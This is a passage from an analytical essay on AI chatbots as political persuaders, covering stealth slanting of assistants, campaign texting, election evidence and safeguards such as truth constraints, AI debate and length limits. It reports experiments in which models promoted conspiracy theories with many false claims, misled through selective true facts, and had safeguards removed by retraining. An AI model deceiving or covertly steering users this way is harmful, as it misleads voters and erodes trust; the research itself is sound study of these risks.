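The average is the right figure for an owner who wants to slant an assistant on a single policy, because it includes the users who never ask about that policy. It is a poor guide to subjects that people bring up every day.

The estimate is also uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the margin of error for comparing two of them would be about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers might halve that. With that smaller margin, the true effect of stealth persuasion could be zero or more than twice the estimate, but it would still be far below 0.36.

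Timing makes the gap between the two methods look larger. Some of the stealth chatbot's arguments were weeks old by the end, while the open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the effect of Kalla's open conversation faded at the same rate, it would fall to 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, about four times the stealth effect instead of ten.

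Kalla tested one policy, using a chatbot built for the study rather than an assistant that people had relied on for years. His chatbot also discussed the policy only if users raised it, whereas another could bring it up unprompted, like the companion that Burtell and Woodside imagined asking its user about a political debate. But people notice when an assistant keeps returning to one subject, as they did when Grok kept bringing up South Africa, so an owner has to choose between having it argue often and keeping its influence hidden.

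### What campaign texts add up to

Campaign chatbots don't hide, but they have to find people who will talk. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told CBS News that the firm had sent over 3 million texts in the 2026 campaign, which led to over 35,000 conversations with voters. That is about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts. If each one moved a voter by 10 points, as in the experiments, the average shift per text would be

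0.012 × 10 ≈ 0.12 percentage points

before any fading. Ace Parsi's campaign did slightly better, with about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7%. The result depends on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Average shift (pp) |
|---|---|
| Vector's reply rate, 10 points per conversation | 0.12 per text |
| Parsi's reply rate, 10 points per conversation | 0.17 per text |
| Vector's reply rate, 4 points per conversation | 0.05 per text |
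| Vector's reply rate, 10 points, 40% left after a month | 0.05 per text |
| Vector's reply rate, 10 points, three texts to each person | 0.35 per person |

The last row matters because a campaign may text the same person several times. If Vector's 3 million texts went to 1 million people, 3.5% of those people had a conversation. The 4-point row reflects a US experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which 2,306 people talked with chatbots that backed Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters by nearly 4 points, and the pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters by 2.3. In Canada and Poland the shifts reached 10 points, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

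These figures assume that a text conversation works like a laboratory one. Santalucia says that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, whereas the typical conversation in the US experiment took about six minutes. But part of that hour is spent waiting for the next text, and short texts contain fewer claims than the long answers that persuaded people in the laboratory. People also choose whether to reply, and if most of those who do already support the candidate, the chatbot has few people left to persuade.

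In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) takes the reply rates as a sign that chatbots failed even in the medium that should suit them best. He compares the chatbots with a canvasser, who has to get a foot in the door before it slams. He thinks the studies test persuasion in "easy-mode", since their participants probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly and treat the AI as a trusted source.

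Chatbots can be worth buying even with a low reply rate, because texts are cheap. In the US election experiment, about one respondent in 25 switched sides on how they would vote if the election were held that day, according to David Rand, one of the study's senior authors. Vector needed about 86 texts for each conversation, so at that rate it would take roughly 2,100 texts to change one vote. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for LLMs, compared with $100 for traditional methods. To match the $100, each text, including its share of the chatbot's costs, would have to cost less than 5 cents. That seems achievable, but it leaves little room for the effect to fade.

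Ordinary campaigning does no better. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Campaigns that reached voters early sometimes had an effect, but it faded by election day. An AI advocate that shifts opinion by a tenth of a point may therefore be as effective as other campaign methods, even though its effect is small.

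#### What the calculation leaves out

The exposure calculation includes only changes in a voter's opinion during the conversation. Campaigns also use the transcripts and scores afterwards. Parsi's campaign planned for human phone bankers to follow up, and he personally called the voters whom the chatbot had scored as strongly disagreeing with him. A later call from the candidate might influence a voter more than the chat did.

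It also assumes that a text has no effect on people who don't reply. This is plausible for opinions, but a text can get someone to vote without persuading them of anything. In an experiment that predates chatbots, Dale and Strauss (2009) sent text reminders to newly registered voters and raised their turnout by about 3 percentage points.

The calculation also leaves out effects that hurt the campaign. Some voters resent hearing from a machine, and Parsi says he called every person who expressed concern about the chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that researchers have largely ignored whether people see such outreach as legitimate. A campaign that measures only opinion change among people who reply won't notice the voters it has annoyed. If one recipient in 500 moved 10 points against the candidate, the campaign would lose 0.02 points per text, a sixth of the gain in the first row of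 the table.

### What happened in recent elections

Many people expected AI to distort the 2024 US election, but *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reported that experts agreed the expected wave of AI misinformation had never come. Voters did receive an automated call imitating President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, but viral falsehoods spread mostly through older methods, such as misleading text posts and real video taken out of context. The AI-generated content that got the most attention supported stories already in circulation, such as the false claim that Haitians in Ohio were eating pets.

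AI advocates did badly too. Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Ohio, tried a voice system that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. Nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI volunteer, according to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*. Three vendors said campaigns would buy their products only if the public never found out. AI use in that election is therefore hard to study, since the campaigns with the most to hide would not have told researchers.

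#### The 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that at least $187 million was spent on adverts made with AI in the 2026 midterms. That is more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). This implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 on such adverts in the 2024 cycle.

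More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one advert in which the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians hide in a Trojan horse. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thinks such adverts often failed because they were absurd, and that voters respond better to true stories from real people. A Dallas voter remembered thinking the adverts he saw were clearly fake but couldn't recall any details.

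These are judgements by strategists and voters, and nobody in the article measured the adverts' effects. A candidate can lose despite an effective advert, and candidates who are behind may be the most willing to try something new. The adverts are also just videos that people made with AI tools, and viewers can't ask them questions, so their failure would be little evidence about chatbots that hold conversations.

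Tadepalli argues that if AI messages were changing minds, the party that used them most should have gained late in the campaign and beaten its polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is good evidence against a large effect from AI adverts, such as a swing of five or ten points.

Comparing the last polls with the election result can't rule out a small effect from the adverts. Polls miss for many reasons, including who answers them, and an error of four points would hide an effect of half a point in either direction. The last polls would also already include any voters persuaded before they were taken. And there is no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether Republicans would have lost by more without the adverts.

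Sacred Heart University and GreatBlue Research surveyed voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey after the election. More than half thought they had seen political content that used AI, as did more than two-thirds of those aged 18 to 34, according to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026). More than seven in ten were worried about misleading AI content, with Republicans slightly more worried than Democrats. These figures don't measure actual exposure, because some voters will have missed good imitations and others will have mistaken real footage for fakes.

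No published study appears to have measured how many votes an AI advocate changed in any real election. The election experiments come closest, but as Rand told the news agency AFP in a report carried by Vanguard, "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

#### False AI content in Britain

In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) tried to judge the harm done by AI-generated falsehoods case by case, using 112 fact-checks that the charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. The falsehoods included fabricated videos, audio and images, as well as false statements by chatbots, and people across the UK had seen them tens of millions of times. About 63% concerned politics, and many of these were announcements falsely attributed to real politicians.

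The researchers asked what each falsehood could plausibly lead to, using a model that considers what the claim is about, how many people believe it, and whether those people can and want to act on it. They found that 46 of the 112 items had a substantial potential to cause or contribute to harm, such as violence, fraud, damage to health, or changes in political attitudes. The other 66 had little or no such potential:

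| Why the item was unlikely to cause harm | Number |
|---|---|
| Too few people believed it | 24 |
| The topic was inconsequential | 19 |
| The claim was only narrowly inaccurate | 17 |
| Believers lacked the means or motive to act on it | 6 |

The 24 items that failed because too few people believed them had still found an audience, so counting views would have overstated their influence.

The 41% figure probably overstates the share of all AI falsehoods that are dangerous, because fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking. Full Fact was certain that AI had played a part in only 33 of the items, and almost certain in 13 more. Most importantly, the study rates the potential for harm and doesn't estimate how many people changed their views or votes. It supports both the sceptics' claim that much false AI content has no effect and the alarmed view that a minority of it could matter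 a great deal.

### Why small effects could still matter

A small average effect can change the result of a close race. Suppose a campaign texts all 300,000 voters in a congressional district once and gets 3,500 conversations, at Vector's reply rate. If one conversation in 25 switches a vote from the opponent to the candidate, 140 votes switch and the margin shifts by 280. Adam Gray won a House seat in California by 187 votes in 2024. But most races aren't nearly that close, and campaigns can't know in advance which ones will be. The estimate also assumes that the switches last until election day and that the opponent has no chatbot.

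#### Assistants that people already use

The exposure argument is much weaker for general assistants, which hundreds of millions of people already use. At that scale, even Kalla's small estimate adds up to many changed minds. In a hypothetical country of 40 million voters, half use an assistant that its owner has slanted on one policy, and half of those users already agree with the slant. If stealth persuasion changes the minds of 1% of the other 10 million, 100,000 people switch sides and the gap between the sides shifts by 200,000, or 0.5% of all voters.

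This would decide only a very close referendum. In an election it would matter less, since people rarely choose a party on one policy. Still, it is far more than the 1,400 votes that Vector's 35,000 conversations would change at a rate of one in 25. The margin of error in Kalla's study probably includes zero, so the true number could be far below 100,000 or about twice as large.

An AI assistant might influence its users' politics even if its owner doesn't intend it to. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites findings that most larger LLMs lean slightly to the left on average, and argues that such leanings may covertly shape how users see reality. It also cites research in which people regarded chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so resisted opposing views less. An unplanned slant would affect the same users in the same way as a deliberate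 one, though it wouldn't make the assistant an AI advocate.

#### Repeated contact over years

Eight weeks is a short part of the time that someone may use an assistant. If each eight-week period added 0.034 standard deviations and nothing faded, a year of use would add 0.22, which is well over half the effect of Kalla's open conversation. But opinions do fade, and in the experiment on ten-month-old conversations almost nothing was left. If people kept a fraction k of the effect from one period to the next, the total would level off at

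0.034 ÷ (1 − k)

With k = 0.4, roughly the share of the effect left a month after a single conversation, the total never exceeds 0.06 standard deviations, however long people use the assistant, while with k = 0.9 it approaches 0.34. The case for alarm about assistants therefore depends heavily on whether repetition makes changes in opinion last, and no experiment on AI advocates has yet run long enough to show whether it does.

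#### What people take for granted

A slanted assistant could also alter politics without changing anyone's opinion on any policy, by influencing which problems people think about. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared the issues that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, considered most important in the 1968 election with the issues the news had covered most. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. This doesn't show whether the coverage shaped voters' priorities, since newspapers also write about what their readers care about, but later experiments found that changing the news people watch changes which issues they rate as important.

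For example, an assistant asked about the cost of housing might always begin with landlords, or always with planning rules, without saying anything false. After some years, its users might assume that whichever it mentions first is the real cause, yet answer a survey question about rent caps as they did before. Kalla's study measured attitudes to a specific policy, so it might not detect such a change. But the claim that such changes occur is hard to refute unless those who make it say in advance which beliefs should change and by how much.

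#### Effects too spread out to see

A study that finds no effect is weak evidence of safety if it could not have detected one. By the rule of thumb for group sizes, a study needs 16 ÷ 0.034² ≈ 14,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, or about 3,500 if earlier answers predict three-quarters of the variation. The Kalla study had roughly 1,050. Election results are even weaker evidence, because a country holds one election at a time and there is no version of that election without AI to compare it with.

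Tadepalli adds that he sees many bot accounts online and no sign that they change anyone's mind. Personal impressions are a poor test of influence, because most people who wrote essays with a biased assistant denied that it had influenced them, although their opinions had moved. Still, an effect too small to find in thousands of people can't be the takeover of public debate that some writers fear. The evidence is compatible with a half-point shift in a close referendum but makes a ten-point shift very unlikely.

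### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Campaigns could measure their chatbots' effect on real votes without surveying voters. Ballots are secret, but US officials publish results for each precinct, the small area served by one polling place, and states record who voted. A vendor could randomly choose precincts where its chatbot texts nobody, then compare their results with those of the other precincts. The comparison would account for people who never reply, voters annoyed by the texts, and any follow-up calls. The exposure calculation relies on guesses about all of these.

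If a party's vote share, after adjusting for earlier elections, has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across precincts, an experiment would need 16 × (3 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 580 precincts in each group to detect an effect of 0.5 points. A large state could supply that many. Detecting the 0.12 points from the exposure calculation would take 10,000 precincts in each group, so several campaigns would have to pool their data. Few have a reason to, since a vendor whose product has no effect would not want to find out.

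Studies should measure both votes and opinions, because one may be a poor guide to the other. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, but that effects on attitudes did not correlate with effects on behaviour. A chatbot could therefore get supporters to the polls while hardly changing anyone's opinion, or change many opinions without changing any votes.

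The most useful missing figure for general assistants is how often users raise political subjects, which AI companies could calculate from records they already have. They could publish the share of users who ask about a given policy each month, including the weeks before an election, without releasing any conversations. Researchers could combine this share with the effect per mention to predict a slanted assistant's effect on any subject, which they can't do with an average from a single policy.

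Researchers could then repeat Kalla's experiment for a year instead of eight weeks, with perhaps 3,500 people per group and several policies that differ in how often people ask about them. Participants would agree beforehand to use a chatbot that might try to influence them, and would learn the details at the end. The surveys would cover people's attitudes, which problems they consider most important, and what they believe causes those problems. Another survey three months after the chatbot stopped arguing would show whether repetition makes a change last.

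If the effect after a year were still about 0.03 standard deviations, even on the subjects people raise most often, the fear of slow influence through assistants would be largely unfounded. If it had grown to 0.2 or more and lasted through the three months, Kalla's conclusion would hold for campaign chatbots but not for the assistants people consult every day.

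## Limits built into the advocate

Disclosing an AI advocate's persuasive intent weakens persuasion, as *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found, but it doesn't change the advocate itself. Designers can instead limit the advocate by restricting it to accurate claims, making it present opposing evidence, pairing it with an opponent or shortening its replies. They can also build an assistant that doesn't argue for a side.

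Researchers have tested some of these limits on thousands of people and others hardly at all. Some limits remove useful information along with the manipulation. An operator who wants to win has little reason to accept most of these limits.

### Restricting the advocate to accurate claims

A truth constraint limits an advocate to accurate claims, which matters because listeners rarely notice false ones. In the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, human persuaders were clearly more successful when they argued for the correct answer, but LLMs gained only a marginal advantage from doing so.

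*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. An LLM then tried either to convince each participant of the theory or to debunk it, and the participant rated it again. Because everyone started out undecided, the researchers could compare the two directions fairly. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

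In the first experiment, the LLM was a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it promoted a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it debunked one, a difference that chance could explain. People who heard the case for a theory thought the AI's arguments were stronger than people who heard the case against did, and their trust in AI rose more. But debunking produced more large changes, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion.

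The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, and its safeguards made little difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. It raised belief by 11.9 points when promoting the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when debunking it.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the same model that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. In the conversations that promoted a theory, the share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6. Debunking lowered belief by 11.0 points, which was not detectably different from before.

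#### How the instruction worked

The truth constraint weakened promotion in two ways. In 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory. Often it began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. Where the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's effect.

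By these figures, weaker arguments account for the drop from 11.9 points to 7.6, and the conversations in which the model refused or changed sides account for the rest, from 7.6 to 4.6. Costello and colleagues mainly emphasize refusals and changes of side, but here weaker arguments explain more than half of the reduction. The split is approximate, because the theories that the model was still willing to defend probably had more facts in their favour.

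The researchers label the whole third experiment exploratory because they didn't register it separately. They also recruited a separate group of participants for it, who were on average about 11 years younger than those in the second experiment. The drop from 11.9 to 4.6 therefore doesn't come from a randomised comparison. But within the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to debunking or promotion, and debunking had more than twice the effect.

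#### Differences between models

The fourth experiment used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. The table combines the results of all four experiments and counts a claim as false if the automated fact-checker scored it below 40 out of 100.

| Model with instructions to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 |
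| GPT-4o, standard | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, with truth constraint | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in 21% of conversations and refused outright in 16%. In most of the others it argued against the theory, so whoever wrote the instructions would have achieved the opposite of what they wanted. This shows that a supplier can build in a truth constraint that usually holds even when a customer asks for lies. The other three suppliers had not done so, and their models complied in 88% to 97% of conversations.

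Among the other three models, more lying did not mean more persuasion. Claude made false claims at less than half the rate of Gemini or Grok and moved belief at least as far. An operator who gives up lying may therefore lose little persuasive power if the accurate facts support the case well enough.

Participants were more careful about what they would repeat in public. Before and after the conversation, the researchers asked them to write an imaginary social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After promotion by Claude or Grok, it rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. If people behave the same way with real posts, listeners would spread an AI advocate's false claim less than they would spread a correction.

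### What the constraint leaves untouched

A truth constraint applies to each claim separately, so it doesn't stop an advocate from presenting evidence selectively. The experiments on conspiracy theories provide some evidence of this. In the second experiment, conversations promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief by 11.9 points on average, and the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised it by 11.5. The researchers call this tactic paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

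A truth constraint would probably do less in a dispute about rent caps, because both sides have accurate facts to use. It would weaken each advocate's case only slightly, and it would protect listeners from little more than outright falsehoods.

Someone also has to decide what counts as accurate. Costello and colleagues called a claim false if it scored below 40, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues, in their 2025 study, called a claim accurate only if it scored above 50. A claim that scored 45 would pass only the first test. Many political claims, such as forecasts that rest on disputed assumptions, probably score between 40 and 50.

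### Making the advocate disclose the other side

A completeness rule would require an advocate to disclose evidence against its own position. The rule could take several forms, and the job-training example shows how much they differ. In that example, a listener who heard about only five favourable studies became 94% sure that the scheme worked, when all twenty studies together justified only 2% confidence.

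Suppose the advocate must also describe the strongest study on the other side. If all the studies are equally informative, one unfavourable study halves the odds:

1.75⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 8.2

The listener is still 89% sure. The rule would work better if one study on the other side were far stronger than the rest, but then the advocate would have an incentive to choose a different one.

Suppose instead that the advocate must link to all twenty studies. Listeners who read them end up with a belief of 2%, but most won't read them. If one listener in ten does and the rest stay at 94%, the average belief is 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 2 ≈ 85%.

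If the advocate must state the totals, as in "Eight studies favour the scheme and twelve don't," a listener has all the information needed to reach 2%. A summary of the record would therefore protect people far better than one counterexample or a link. But someone must first count the studies, and on many policies researchers disagree about which ones to include.

No published experiment appears to have tested a completeness rule on AI advocates, but older research on messages written by people points to a risk. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of experiments found that messages that raised and rebutted opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that only mentioned opposing arguments were slightly less persuasive. An LLM required to mention a counterargument will almost certainly try to rebut it, so a badly written rule could make the advocate more persuasive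 by making it look fair.

Any experiment on AI persuasion could easily include a test of disclosure rules. All participants would talk with the same one-sided advocate, but for some it would also have to describe one opposing study, provide a link or state the totals. Researchers would then ask participants what they think of the policy and what share of the studies support it. A good rule should bring their estimates of that share closer to the true figure. A rule that made people trust the advocate more while their estimates stayed wrong would do harm.

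Someone outside the campaign would also need to supply the record, since a campaign's chatbot may hold no opposing evidence.

### Giving the listener two advocates

Designers can have two AI systems argue against each other in front of the listener, instead of relying on one advocate to present both sides. The idea comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that a person could judge a debate between two such systems. They hoped that a false claim would be hard to defend against an opponent with a strong incentive to expose it.

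Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of them, to judge whether factual claims about it were true. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. Participants could question the AI in both formats.

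The share of correct judgements rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with a single adviser. The single adviser was dangerous because it could persuade people towards either the right or the wrong answer. Only 49% of people who started with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

Among people with mainstream views, accuracy was 15.2 points higher after a debate than after a session with one adviser, but among the sceptics the difference was 4.7 points and could be due to chance. The sceptics had also gained from the single adviser, so debate had less to add.

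*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific and technological topics. Each participant judged one debate, in which each side had three turns of at most 100 words. The share of participants with the correct answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. With a single adviser, the share did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

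Accuracy rose in both studies, so listeners did learn something from the opposing advocates, who didn't merely cancel each other out. But the gain in the newer study is less impressive than it looks. The debate group began below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two answers, so some of its rise may be a drift back towards that level. The percentages fit groups of 92 people for the debate and 80 for the single adviser, which are small enough that chance could explain the 9-point difference between their final scores.

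Carro and colleagues also asked some participants a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could also be due to chance. People may learn the answer to the question under debate without learning much about the subject.

#### How opposition can fail

A manipulative style still gives an AI advocate an advantage when it faces an opponent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. Both AI debaters had the same facts and could not invent any. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim that would anchor the reader's judgement. This shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence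 interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

The study was too small to show which of the four tactics worked. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six LLM judges, so they had already screened the tactics for persuasiveness. A campaign could select its tactics in the same way.

A debate between two copies of one model may also favour one side, even though the format looks fair. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which used LLMs as judges, models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own views. If the same holds with human listeners, the advantage would go to whichever side the model's training had favoured.

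An operator could also control both advocates and decide which one wins. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) put two AI agents in front of one listener. One tried to persuade, and the other raised objections before agreeing. Listeners tended to be persuaded too. Paired advocates therefore protect people only if neither side's operator wants it to lose, and a listener can't tell this from the conversation.

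#### From puzzles to politics

The questions in these experiments had right answers, so the researchers could measure whether judgements improved. Other questions, such as whether rent caps are fair, have no agreed answer, and a debate on them could at best ensure that people have heard the main arguments on each side. Equal time also doesn't correct a lopsided record, as the job-training example showed.

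Opposition can also come afterwards. In the conspiracy experiments, everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read that the AI had probably misled them, and talked with another AI that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This is the strongest result for any safeguard in this group, but it combined a disclosure with a rebuttal and came within minutes. The rebuttal was also correct. Someone who has talked with a campaign's chatbot would need to know that a rebuttal existed and want to hear it.

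Listeners can also argue against the AI themselves. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some participants defended their own view against an AI that took the other side. Compared with people who wrote an essay without an AI partner, they were less hostile to their opponents afterwards (by 0.33 standard deviations) and less polarised in their opinions (by 0.43 standard deviations). The AI's arguments were partly responsible, so an exercise that reduces hostility may also persuade. If one company chose the AI's side for all its users, they could all move toward that side.

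### Shorter and slower replies

A limit on length and speed would target claim density. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed AI advocates until the AIs only matched coached debaters. Their test had another purpose, but it gives an idea of what a limit would achieve.

The limit also removes useful information. Claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. If 81% of the missing claims were accurate, as in the 2025 experiments, the limit removed about 20 accurate claims and 5 inaccurate ones.

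A milder limit might remove less, but it might also reduce persuasion less. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested short replies, which cut the AI's output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588 with no detectable loss of persuasion. The short replies may have kept the claims that mattered most. If so, a word limit would also let a dishonest advocate keep its most effective claims.

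Operators could partly get round a limit on message length by holding longer conversations. An unrestricted advocate wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation. An advocate limited to 55 words per reply, sending one every 92 seconds, would need about 35 replies and 53 minutes to write as much. Few people would stay that long in one sitting, but a campaign that texts voters could spread the replies over several weeks.

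Slower, shorter replies also raised ratings of the AI's human-likeness by 7.5 points. That is a drawback where the danger is a fake persona. Operators of such personas already have a reason to imitate human pace, and a rule requiring it of all AI advocates would make the fake ones harder to spot.

### Assistants that don't argue

An assistant can also help people think about a political question without taking a side. It could give a balanced summary, but "balanced" can mean different things. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), the balanced chatbot neither opposed nor endorsed anything the participant said. A chatbot could be neutral towards the user in this way without giving any evidence. A summary that presents evidence in proportion to the record is harder to write, and people would dispute what the record contains, as they would under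 a completeness rule.

Another option is an assistant that mainly asks questions. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested one on 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed work requirements for Medicaid (the US health programme for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or ending federal funding for public broadcasting.

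Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Its replies were two or three sentences long. If someone asked it for a fact, it told them to look it up. Other participants answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

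The researchers scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their views and how they treated counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups, so about 62% of them did better than the typical control group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing. The researchers found a benefit only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

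The chatbot didn't increase the total amount of opinion change. From start to finish, people who used the chatbot moved 0.73 points on a seven-point scale, while the control group, who watched the video, moved 0.79. But chatbot users tended to shift earlier. About 30% of them had changed their answer before the discussion began, compared with 17% of the control group, who changed more during the discussion.

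By contrast, people who answered the questions on their own felt they understood the policy less well, yet took more extreme positions than the control group. Asking people to think harder may therefore not be enough unless something responds to what they write.

The chatbot may help less than the results suggest. Google's open model Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to the habits it had just encouraged. The researchers checked its scores against another Google model and a sample of 108 messages, which makes this less likely. Everyone in a group had also done the same exercise, but in a real forum most people would skip it.

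Nobody tried to persuade the participants after they had reflected, so the experiment can't show whether reflection protects people from manipulation. Questions can also steer people's opinions. A chatbot that asked every user what a rent cap might do to new construction, and never what it might do for existing tenants, would be slanted without making a single claim. Li and colleagues instructed their chatbot to be neutral, and the direction of opinion change did not differ between the groups.

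### Who would accept a limit

An operator who wants to win will consider how much each limit weakens the advocate's ability to persuade. A truth constraint does little harm to the side with the better evidence. Debunking was about as effective with the constraint as without it, so an honest advocate could adopt it even if its rival went on lying. A side that needs false claims would lose more and is therefore less likely to adopt it. Campaigns that speak in their own name also have reason to accept the constraint, because a voter can publish a chatbot's lie.

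An advocate that accepted a length limit matching the human pace would give up about 4.2 points per conversation while its rival kept them. If both sides accepted the limit, neither would lose ground, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. Completeness rules are even worse for the operator because they directly help the other side. Campaigns are unlikely to adopt either rule voluntarily. Debates and reflection tools need a host with no stake in the result, such as a broadcaster, a library or an election authority.

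The supplier of a model can impose a limit that its customers would refuse, as GPT-5.2's behaviour shows. The safeguard then depends on the supplier's judgement about what is true. Few people would object to such a limit on claims that the Moon landing was a hoax, but a supplier that applied the same training to disputed claims about immigration would be deciding which side could use its product. Hackenburg and colleagues worry about this leverage over public debate.

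Open-weight models weaken every limit that a supplier imposes, because anyone can download the published model, run it privately and retrain it. An operator can remove a truth constraint or choose a model without one. The operator does not need a large model to persuade people, as the reward-model experiments showed and research cited in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) also suggests. Closed models can be vulnerable too, since researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-4o by training it further.

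Supplier limits still bind the general assistants that hundreds of millions of people use, and they stop operators who lack the skill or patience to retrain a model. They do little against a covert operation that has both.

Listeners can apply some limits without the operator's consent. A voter could paste a campaign chatbot's answer into a separate assistant and ask what the answer left out, and open-weight models would let a charity or newspaper offer this as a service. The campaign couldn't refuse this kind of paired advocate. However, voters would have to use it, and the second assistant may share the first one's mistakes.

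None of these limits would stop an operator from running many fake personas. Each persona could make one accurate claim, briefly and politely, and still add to the false appearance of a majority.

| Safeguard | Route addressed | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth constraint | False claims | Costello and colleagues: rise in conspiracy belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while debunking still worked | Allows selective evidence; comparison between separate experiments |
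| Completeness rule | Selective evidence | No published test on AI advocates found | Needs an agreed record of the evidence |
| Paired advocates | Selective evidence and apparent authority | Rahman and colleagues: 70% correct after a debate, 60% after one adviser; Carro and colleagues: 41% correct before a debate, 58% after | Manipulative style still worked in Liu and colleagues' debates; no test on political opinions |
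| Limits on length and speed | Claim density | Hackenburg and colleagues: effect fell by 4.2 points | Removes accurate claims too; makes AI seem more human |
| Reflection tools | One-sided argument in general | Li and colleagues: better discussions (0.31 standard deviations), same total opinion change | No test of whether users later resist an advocate |

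## Rules for developers, campaigns and platforms

Limits on AI advocates protect people only if someone has to adopt them. AI companies, legislators and researchers have written or proposed many rules. Most concern who is speaking, how many accounts one operator runs, or whether a claim is false. Hardly any cover an AI advocate that argues openly, using true but selectively chosen facts.

### What AI companies allow

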